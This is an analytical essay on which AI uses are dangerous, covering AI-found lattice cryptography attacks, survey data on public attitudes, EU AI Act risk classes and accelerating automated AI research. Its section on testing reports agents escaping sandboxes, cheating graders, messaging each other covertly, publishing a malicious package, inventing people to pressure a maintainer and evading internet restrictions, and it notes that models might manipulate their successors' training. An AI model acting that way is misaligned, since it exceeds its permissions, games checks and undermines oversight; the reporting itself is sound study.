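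Results about *lattice cryptography* have more to do with ordinary life. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and some encryption relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices with hundreds of dimensions. Governments and companies have begun to adopt this encryption because a large quantum computer could break older methods. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results that unreleased Claude models had found, along with machine-checked proofs. According to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026), the main result was an algorithm that in theory solves some of the problems behind two US standards, ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

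The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent group of cryptographers, examined the findings. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack "falls far short" of compromising the current standards.

The algorithm needs a quantum computer and runs in *quasi-polynomial* time. A lattice of this kind has several components of equal size n, and the number of steps grows roughly like n raised to the power log n. If n doubles from 256 to 512, that formula, ignoring constants, rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an exponential formula, 2ⁿ, would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the components bigger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

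But the constants are so large that CIRG estimates even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The new attack therefore needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already impractical. The standards also gain security by adding components while keeping n at 256, so the improvement does not directly carry over to them.

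The group expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether a real break will then require fewer resources. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that these structured lattice problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though he too thinks the attack is impractical. Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Some of the findings in the same set of papers strengthen the case for encryption based on *unstructured* lattices, which is less efficient.

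Earlier AI findings had changed people's decisions. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude had found an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day (Coin Insider, *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*). In December, US security agencies acknowledged that recent discoveries by AI companies have implications for encryption in use today, although they saw no immediate or widespread threat (Biometric Update, *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones.

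So checkable mathematics can affect the world outside mathematics. This counts against the idea that a safely confined prover must be unimportant, but it doesn't answer the challenge Yudkowsky and Soares set, because a theorem about lattices wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The danger also differs from the one they describe. People could read a proof of an attack and use it to do harm even if the AI that wrote it had no goals and never left its sandbox (an isolated environment for running software).

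A proof checker offers no protection against this, because it confirms only that a result is true, and a true result may be exactly what an attacker needs. It also does not explain what the result means in practice. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, stresses that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications that people attribute to it. People had to judge those implications themselves. Anthropic gave its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and they worked out what the attack would cost against real systems. Human review can take longer than the discovery. In July, Anthropic published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude developed it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that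 it was correct.

A company could instead restrict the questions it gives its AI, and refuse to look for attacks on encryption. Defenders would then learn less. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan wants people with the best AI models to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it more. The rule would also miss some research that leads to attacks. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. The conjecture isn't about encryption, so the rule would not have covered it.

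### What happened during testing

Developers have to train and test an AI system before they know what it can do, and giving the finished system only harmless tasks does not address dangers during that stage. In July and August 2026, two developers and a British government institute reported that agents had acted against real organisations during such tests.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out of that environment and searched for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning shot in which agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

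Much of the activity came from agents that would not give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would require more, and they kept going for days without improving their scores.

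The agents were not supposed to communicate. They had separate tasks in separate runs, but they found ways to leave messages, share discoveries and divide up the work. Unplanned cooperation of this kind could undermine Drexler's services. This is an imperfect test of his design, though, because the agents were copies of general models under weak safeguards, and he had in mind narrower systems with bounded jobs.

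OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions had described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

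The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

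The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a third case. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise between 25 and 28 July. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst of these, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

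AISI had switched off the developers' filters and deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were acting on real people. Incidents occurred in about one run in 12 at AISI and one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review, but the two groups ran such different tests that neither rate is much of a guide to ordinary use.

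A defender of the harmless-tasks plan could fairly object that hacking is not a harmless task. Testing an AI is also a way of using it, and testers can restrict that use like any other. AISI, for example, now requires a positive reason before it gives an agent internet access.

Giving a capable model an ordinary task does not guarantee that it will stay within its limits. The OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős conjecture also took on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on an internal channel. Instead, it got around the restrictions that kept it off the internet and posted them publicly, because the contest rules asked entrants to do so. No serious harm followed, and other contestants built on its idea.

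OpenAI also found related behaviour in training, before the hacking test began. It reports that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the incident. Declining to sell a model for dangerous purposes doesn't remove this risk, because the company still has to train the model.

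None of this shows that a very capable system will pursue aims of its own. Anthropic saw no sign of a model doing that, and the agents in all three cases were mostly trying too hard to do what people had asked. The evidence does support the claim that a system can use its general abilities outside its assigned task, at least when safeguards are weak. Developers have had some success in reducing this. After the problems with the long-running model, OpenAI paused access to it, trained it to remember its instructions better and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. OpenAI then reported several weeks without any serious circumvention. The Hugging Face incident happened in tests where those safeguards were not switched on.

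According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, no single application reveals everything a model can do, so a good record in one job is also weak evidence of how the model will behave in another. Some rules therefore apply to a model's capabilities, however it is used.

### Many small benefits

Perhaps no single use has to change the world's prospects. A company could allow thousands of modest uses, each bounded and easy to check, and their combined benefits might be large. In October, for instance, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and the developers released a fix before announcing the problem. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme while it was still a proposal. Neither case required giving an AI control over anything important.

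Yudkowsky and Soares answer versions of this reply by saying that such uses may be interesting but do nothing to prevent another developer from destroying the world with a superintelligence. If they are right about that danger, fixing bugs cannot make up for it, however many are fixed. People who think the danger is small, or who expect to have other ways of dealing with it, can reasonably count the fixed bugs as a benefit.

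But small improvements could also reduce the danger itself. An AI that tried to break into other systems would have a harder time if most of their flaws were already fixed, and a careful maintainer stopped the agent in AISI's test. The supplement looks for one decisive use and doesn't consider how much protection many small ones might provide together. However, the same models that help defenders find flaws can help attackers find them, and nobody has shown which side gains more over time. Modest uses can also add up to harm, as Kulveit and colleagues argue about AI taking over the work of governments and companies.

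A company that wants only modest uses also has to explain why it needs a more capable model, since its existing models can already handle many of those uses. The usual answer is that better models do modest jobs better. The cryptographic results are a good example, since they came from some of Anthropic's strongest systems. But to get a model that is better at finding bugs, the company first has to train and test it, which carries risks however modest the uses it later allows.

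## Why do informed people disagree about which uses are dangerous?

Even a company that wants only modest uses has to decide which uses are modest, and people who know AI well disagree about that. One such dispute took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write. It began with *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) argued that a system that can't reliably follow the rules of chess should not run armies or infrastructure. He suggested pausing the widespread rollout of generative AI in safety-critical fields until it could follow rules much more reliably.

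His evidence came from models of that year, such as OpenAI's o3, which could explain the rules of chess and still break them. Models have improved a lot since then, but the commenters mostly argued about which roles are safety-critical, even though several agreed that nobody should put an unreliable system in such a role.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, did not think such deployment had started. This surprised Steven Adler, who used to work on safety there, because people already used OpenAI's models heavily in healthcare. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, asked whether AI research and data-centre security should count too.

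People may disagree about whether a use is dangerous because they describe it differently, expect different failures, or compare it with different alternatives. They may also give different weight to its harms and to the freedoms it affects, or disagree about who may impose a risk on whom.

### "Healthcare" is not one use

Barak replied to Adler that healthcare is a broad term. He would not consider a language model safety-critical if it were used for medical paperwork, but he would if it were connected to a surgical robot. Adler thought the distinction was fair.

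Barak answered Kokotajlo in the same way, saying that a model that looks for unusual activity in a data centre can be a useful extra layer of security, provided it doesn't replace the staff and nobody relies on it to catch everything. In AI research, he was comfortable with models working in isolated environments under employees' supervision, but considered it a completely different matter to let them carry out large training runs with little or no supervision. Kokotajlo had been thinking of many capable agents that write code and monitor the data centre much as employees would, though he wasn't claiming that any company had gone that far. They disagreed less once each had described the use he had in mind.

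Describing a use in more detail does not always settle the disagreement. Barak also would not call patients' questions to a chatbot safety-critical, because the chatbot doesn't make the decision by itself. But a patient who asks at three in the morning whether her chest pain can wait may have nobody else to ask, and the answer may determine whether she goes to hospital.

Dave Orr, another commenter, made a similar distinction about intelligence work. He saw little new danger in giving analysts a language model as one more unreliable source, since weighing unreliable sources is their job. He thought nobody was ready for a model that recommended actions without a human analyst checking them. Barak and Orr both look at whether a person makes the final decision. That will not reassure anyone who expects busy people to follow a model's recommendations because they are fluently written.

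Many Americans would restrict medical uses of AI even when those uses exclude a definitive diagnosis. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 US adult citizens in April which uses of publicly available AI tools they would allow. For definitive diagnoses and treatment plans, 59 percent said no and 18 percent said yes. For medical information without a definitive diagnosis, 54 percent said no and 27 percent said yes. An earlier poll, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses*, had found the same percentages for medical information.

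### Accidents, sabotage and excessive zeal

Marcus worried about accidents, in which a system breaks a rule because it is unreliable. One commenter thought software could solve this by making the model choose from a list of valid answers. Such a list would prevent illegal chess moves but not legal moves that lose the game.

Cole Wyeth had nearly the opposite worry, that a system could be able to follow rules but have no motivation of its own to follow people's moral rules, so better chess play would not reassure him. Kokotajlo compared agents in a data centre to employees who pose an insider threat, because the agents could sabotage the company's security work or their successor AI systems. Barak also compared current models to employees, but he imagined employees with measurable skills and a small chance of doing something completely crazy.

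These expectations affect how people read the same evidence. A thousand runs without an accident are fairly reassuring if failures are random and the runs resemble real work, but much less so if a system might behave well only while somebody is testing it.

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and these incidents can support either view. Someone who expects agents to be overzealous can blame the instructions and the faulty isolation. Someone who expects sabotage can reply that the same barriers would also have failed against an agent with worse aims.

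Barak expects the hardest period to come when failures are rare enough that people are tempted to hand over sensitive work to AI, but nobody can reliably make failures rarer. Whether people should hand it over depends on how often the system fails and how much harm each failure does.

### An agent with access to the bank account

This invented example illustrates how two reasonable people can reach opposite verdicts. A personal agent can access its user's email and payments. It saves the user $2,000 a year, and the only serious danger is that a thief tricks it into sending away $100,000.

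The expected yearly loss is the yearly chance of the theft multiplied by $100,000. The agent saves $2,000 a year, so it breaks even if that chance is 2 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5 percent expects to lose $500 a year and calls the agent sensible, while someone who puts it at 5 percent expects to lose $5,000 and calls it reckless. They disagree only about the chance of the theft, which probably neither of them has measured.

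If the same failure also cost other people $400,000, perhaps because the agent forwarded the thief's false invoices to the user's clients, the total loss would be $500,000 and the break-even chance would fall to 0.4 percent. The expected loss would then exceed the benefit even at the optimist's estimate of 0.5 percent.

| Yearly chance of the theft | Average yearly result for the user | Average yearly result for everyone |
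|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $1,600 gain | Break-even |
| 0.5% | $1,500 gain | $500 loss |
| 2% | Break-even | $8,000 loss |
| 5% | $3,000 loss | $23,000 loss |

At 0.5 percent the user still comes out ahead, so a user who ignored the clients would keep the agent.

These calculations treat a loss of $100,000 as fifty times as bad as a loss of $2,000. The larger loss would be even worse for someone whose entire savings are $100,000. If such a user counts it as twice as bad, the break-even chance for the user alone drops from 2 percent to 1 percent.

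The optimist and the pessimist might still agree on what to do. If the bank capped the agent's transfers at $5,000 a year, and the agent remained just as useful, the user's break-even chance would rise to 40 percent. Both would then accept the risk to the user without settling whose estimate was right. But the cap would not protect the clients, because the agent reaches them by email.

### Compared with what?

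People also lose money to fraud when they handle their own email, a risk the example has so far left out. If the user alone had a 1 percent chance each year of losing the same $100,000, and the agent replaced that risk with its own, the break-even chance would rise from 2 percent to 3 percent. Someone who expected the agent to have a 2.5 percent chance of failure each year would reject it if they compared it with a risk-free alternative, but accept it if they compared it with the user.

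Two commenters, AnthonyC and ACCount, made this kind of objection to Marcus. AnthonyC pointed out that people do not reliably follow rules either. ACCount argued that organisations get reliable decisions from unreliable people by having them check one another, and could do the same with AI. If the AI then made fewer mistakes than people, ACCount would let it replace them. The weakness in ACCount's argument is that two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, whereas two people who check each other's work often make different ones.

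Orr suggested that regulators could require evidence that a system keeps risk at or below the level of "the reasonable alternative", but people may disagree about what that alternative is. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public whether developers should build an AI that teaches elementary school. One supporter thought of children who cannot leave their beds, for whom the alternative may be no lessons at all. An opponent said that people need human interaction to learn properly, which makes sense if the alternative is a teacher in a classroom. Another supporter would have changed sides if schools used the AI to replace teachers and save money. All three could agree about how well the AI teaches and still compare it with different alternatives.

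A comparison between an AI and people also depends on which people are chosen and how tired they are. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, a survey about Britain's National Health Service, found that 58 percent of respondents trusted a doctor to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke, but only 45 percent did when the question described the doctor as being at the end of a long and busy shift. Doctors do work long shifts, so a trial that compared an AI only with rested doctors would make the AI look worse, relative to doctors, than it would be on an ordinary night.

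If an approved AI disputed a doctor's diagnosis, 55 percent of respondents wanted a second doctor to review the case, and only 7 percent would follow the AI because it might be more accurate. A second review is attractive where another doctor is available.

People compare AI with humans on more than accuracy. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people favour AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Someone who thinks children need individual attention from an adult could accept that an AI explains fractions better than most teachers and still oppose using it to teach.

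### Harms, freedoms and other people

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree because they value different things. Suppose both know how often a police face-recognition system finds a suspect and how often it picks out the wrong person. One fears crime and trusts the police. The other objects that the police could use it to find out who attended a protest, and would object even if it never made a mistake.

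Both kinds of concern seem to matter to the public. In *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, Jungherr (2026) found that support for police use of AI depends strongly on whether people expect benefits from AI, and also on their trust in institutions and concern about security. Attitudes to privacy did not fully explain this support. Germans supported state uses less than people in other countries did, but still accepted many of them.

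In YouGov's April poll, 77 percent of respondents would not let publicly available tools identify private individuals in images without their consent, and 7 percent would. Some people who would deny this power to the public might grant it to the police, and others might do the reverse.

Who bears the risk matters as well as how large it is. Suppose everyone agrees that the agent in the earlier example has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year. Its expected harm is then $500 a year, $100 to the user and $400 to the clients. The benefits exceed the expected harm by $1,500, so someone who compares only the totals would approve. Someone who thinks people should not risk other people's money would object, because the clients never agreed to the risk and get none of the savings.

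Insurance could resolve much of this dispute. The user would still come out ahead after paying about $400 a year for a policy that fully compensated the clients. Insurance would work less well for a surgical robot, because money cannot compensate someone who has died.

A use can also harm people when it works exactly as intended. *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, an earlier version of the study by Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), quotes a participant who opposed an AI telemarketer because it threatened the participant's job. Making the AI more reliable would increase that threat.

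Many people want a say in the use of AI, or at least advance notice of it. For each of four possible uses of AI in the health service, 58 to 63 percent of respondents to a King's College London survey wanted patients to be told in advance. Three-quarters wanted officials to approve and regulate AI tools for patient care even if that slowed adoption, while 17 percent would let doctors choose tools freely.

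However, people do not always want the government to make the final decision. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67 percent of 1,976 US adults polled said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. In the same poll, 49 percent supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and 21 percent favoured deployment.

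### Ten uses, 197 people

Mun and colleagues looked more closely than most pollsters at why people accept or reject a use. They recruited 197 people online, choosing them for diversity of age and ethnicity. About half judged five jobs AI might take over, and the rest judged five personal health tools. For each use, participants said whether developers should build the AI, whether they would use it themselves, how confident they were, and what would change their minds. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's average scores.

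| AI use | Developers should build it | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| Healthier food suggestions | 90% | 79% |
| Summaries of health research | 89% | 80% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
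| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

Participants were almost evenly divided over the AI lawyer. Fear of replacing workers cannot fully explain such splits, since an AI that did the work of an IT specialist had wide support. Participants were also fairly confident in their views. Of the five jobs, they were most confident about whether to build the AI teacher, with an average of 4.1 out of 5.

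The researchers then compared a language model's labels with human judgments on 100 answers and used the model to sort the written reasons. *Cost-benefit* reasons were about results, such as giving more people access to medical advice. *Rule-based* reasons treated the act itself as right or wrong, as when one participant called it immoral for an AI to try to sell people things. Cost-benefit reasons dominated for the nutrition planner and the IT specialist, the two uses with the least disagreement. Rule-based reasons were most common for the teacher (30 percent) and the lawyer (22 percent).

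People who gave rule-based reasons were considerably less likely to want a use developed. This doesn't establish that the rules led them to that view, because someone who already dislikes a use may cite a rule to explain why.

Moral concerns could also count in favour of AI. Fairness came up in 66 percent of the answers about the benefits interviewer, and one supporter thought an AI might be less biased than a human official. Another participant would accept the interviewer only if it screened applications and left the decisions to people.

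Participants' views of the uses in the survey varied with the kind of knowledge they had about AI. Those who often used generative AI were more favourable, while those who understood more about AI ethics were less favourable.

Broader surveys find similar divisions. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 84 percent of AI experts but 44 percent of the US public are positive about AI's effect on medical care. On jobs, the figures are 73 and 23 percent. The experts may understand the systems better, but they are also less likely than most people to lose work to them. Familiarity seems to do little to remove worry. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48 percent of daily users.

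### Is this conversation safe?

People disagree about safety even when they read the same few lines of text. Companies often ask raters to label conversations as safe or unsafe, but a single label for each conversation hides any disagreement among the raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023) preserved this disagreement. It collected more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations from large and diverse groups of raters, and examined how the ratings varied with raters' backgrounds.

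Researchers could not always tell why raters disagreed. Some differences reflected sincere beliefs, while others came from careless rating, badly designed questions or poor conversations. Careless ratings are errors that a company should remove. Sincere differences are harder to deal with, because a company that trains a filter on the majority's labels is also choosing whose view of safety the filter applies.

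### Which class does the law put it in?

Lawyers and engineers can consult a definition, which could help them agree more. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses, allows *high-risk* uses under strict requirements, imposes transparency duties on others, and leaves most of the rest alone. A system's category depends heavily on its purpose.

appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* sorted 628 German AI startups into these classes. The researchers collected 2,451 uses from the startups' public descriptions, had five language models vote on each, and then had two human reviewers check the results. They gave each startup the class of its riskiest use. Of the 559 startups they could classify, 25.4 percent were high-risk, 26.3 percent had transparency duties and 48.3 percent were low-risk. None had a prohibited use.

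The institute contrasts the 25.4 percent with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. But the Commission was counting applications, whereas the institute was counting startups with at least one high-risk application. The startups had about four uses each, so if every use independently had a 7 percent chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of the startups would have at least one high-risk use. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain firms, so the share of uses that are high-risk may well be higher than 7 percent, but the study doesn't refute the Commission's estimate.

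The reviewers and the models also classified some startups differently based on the same descriptions. The reviewers' final labels matched the models' in 89.6 percent of cases. In 49 of the 58 mismatches, the models had labeled a startup high-risk and the reviewers labeled it low-risk. Under the models' labels, 35 percent of the startups would have been high-risk instead of 25 percent. The reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own, so they might have disagreed more often otherwise.

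Neither the models nor the reviewers could classify another 69 startups, often because the class depended on details that the public descriptions left out. One company sold software that predicts the condition of batteries. The software might be high-risk if it performed a safety function in critical infrastructure, but the description did not make clear whether it did. Software that predicts when machines need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind turbine. A program that plans shifts may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

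Earlier research had found even more uncertainty. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) assessed more than 100 AI systems in businesses against drafts of the law. It classified 18 percent as high-risk, 42 percent as low-risk and 40 percent as unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the smaller share of unclear cases in the later one doesn't prove that the final law is clearer.

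People who build AI systems also struggle to classify them. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave an online questionnaire based on the Act to 78 employees of a large international company. They watched 11 of them classify systems from their own work, including one that estimates voltages in local power grids and one that detects fights in video from trains. The other 67 worked alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Ten of the observed employees answered a follow-up survey, and five of those felt confident using the questionnaire by themselves. The study did not measure how often people chose the right class.

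Some of the confusion came from the law's wording. A "safety component" can make a system high-risk, but the AI Act defines the term differently from the EU's rules on machinery, so an engineer who knows the machinery rules may misclassify a system. Several participants also considered a different use from the one in question, much as Kokotajlo and Barak had at first. They thought about how somebody might misuse their system rather than about its intended use.

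Official guidance can settle some of these questions, but it can also introduce new vague terms. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission has published draft guidelines with examples from various sectors. When the Commission clarified the definition of an AI system in 2025, however, it excluded some systems with "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the Commission did not define this phrase.

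People who agree completely about the law can still disagree about what is dangerous. A lawyer can think a legally high-risk system is well worth using, or keep her own children away from one that is legally low-risk.

### What would change people's minds?

When Mun and colleagues' participants said what would change their view of a use, they often named something researchers could test. In 53 percent of answers, it was the system working better or worse than they expected, for example if an AI medical adviser often missed the right diagnosis. In 40 percent, it was how people used the system, and in 36 percent, it was the system's effect on society. Some answers named more than one condition, and about 7 percent named none, for instance because the participant would not change position.

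Estimates of common failures are the easiest to test. Suppose 100 people use the personal agent for a year and none suffers the theft. This would happen less than 1 percent of the time if each person's yearly chance of theft were 5 percent, and about 61 percent of the time if it were 0.5 percent. The pessimist who estimated 5 percent would therefore have good reason to reconsider.

The company would need more evidence to show that the agent is safe enough for the clients too. To be 95 percent confident that each user's yearly chance of theft is below 0.4 percent, it would need about 750 users to go a year without a theft. This calculation assumes that thefts are independent and the risk stays the same. But a thief who discovers one trick could use it against every copy of the agent on the same day, and an update could change the agent's behaviour before the year ends. As Thompson pointed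 out, nobody can run such a trial for launch on warning.

When people disagree about how to describe a use, asking someone who knows is often more helpful than running an experiment. A reviewer could ask the battery company where customers install its software, for example. Researchers can also measure how often tired doctors miss a stroke, or how many children would otherwise go without lessons, but they can't settle by measurement whether a country should accept the shortage of doctors or teachers that makes an AI look good by comparison.

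Knowing how often a system fails doesn't settle how much anonymity people should give up for more arrests, or whether a small risk to strangers requires their permission. Evidence may still narrow such disputes, for example by showing that a system leads to hardly any arrests. But people with different principles can draw opposite conclusions from the same good record. One participant supported the AI lifestyle coach because it might improve some people's health, but would have opposed it if it "caused harm to even one person". A coach with millions of users would almost certainly harm somebody eventually, even if it helped nearly everyone else.

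## Is using AI to build better AI a use to avoid?

Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether AI research should count as a safety-critical use, and informed people disagree about this question more than any other. *Automated AI research* is the use of AI systems to design, train or improve AI systems. Some researchers consider it the most dangerous use because it could produce much more capable systems faster than anyone can check them. Others see it as the best hope of making AI safe because people may be too slow to solve the problem by themselves.

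### How the loop works

An AI company trains a model and uses it for AI research. The model writes code, runs experiments and prepares training data, so the company's researchers find improvements sooner. They build those improvements into the next model, which is better at research and takes over more of the work, so they finish the model after that even sooner.

Using AI to build better AI is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, but writers use the term in two senses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) uses it for an AI system designing and developing its successor without any human intervention. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* uses it for the whole process in which AI does a growing share of the work. A ban on recursive self-improvement would permit nearly everything that companies do today if it used the first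 definition, but might forbid most of it if it used the second.

Research can get faster without continuing to accelerate. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build each new model without AI's help. If AI cuts that to six months for every model, the company moves twice as fast and stays at that speed. If instead each model cuts the time needed to build the next by a fifth, the build times fall from 12 months to 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9. Five models then take about 40 months instead of 60, and the sixth takes less than four. Research keeps accelerating only if the added help from better models outweighs the slowdown as easy ideas run out. A shortage of computing power or data could also stop the acceleration.

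Shorter gaps between models leave less time to check each one before it helps build the next. Anthropic warned investors of this when it applied to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company added that a model could pass on its flaws to later models, where people would struggle to find them. A model might also do this deliberately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, notes that systems used throughout an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate both their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

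When a company uses AI to build better AI, the developer is also the user, and the model that does the research may never go on sale. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A limit on automated AI research would therefore leave today's chatbots, tutors and coding tools on the market. It would change what a company's researchers may ask their internal models to do, which computers those models control, and who has to approve their work. The public would mostly notice that new products arrived later. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was complying with the limit, since a rule that applies when a model is released would come too late.

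### Two years of progress in one

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, got an unusually close look at this work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed staff. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

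The main published evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant, but there were some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

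Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling the pace of research. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, a gain that would previously have taken three years.

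In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) extends the calculation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has diminishing returns. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so Cotra estimates that roughly ten times as much labour is needed, with a lot of uncertainty.

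That is close to the estimate from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a gain for each person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

*My picture of the present in AI* had earlier used the same reasoning to reach a much lower estimate, that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain was smaller because engineering is only part of researchers' work, and progress depends on more than their work.

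The philosopher Toby Ord reads METR's published scores differently. One of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and Ord argues that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Rodriguez thinks this is a fair point about the scores, but replies that the scores were not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

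Readers cannot judge that reply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, publishing proof that the loop has begun would help other companies start their own.

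METR's figures also come mostly from tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. METR looked for shortages of compute, data or ideas that might slow progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones. But its view changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its conclusion. The evidence is fairly good that Anthropic has sped up and that AI is a large part of the reason. The evidence is much weaker on whether the speed-up will keep growing, and the loop would be most dangerous if it did.

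### Anthropic's own line

Anthropic had already set a *capability threshold* for AI that speeds up AI development, a level of ability at which extra duties apply whatever customers use the model for. The company would reach this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, where automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

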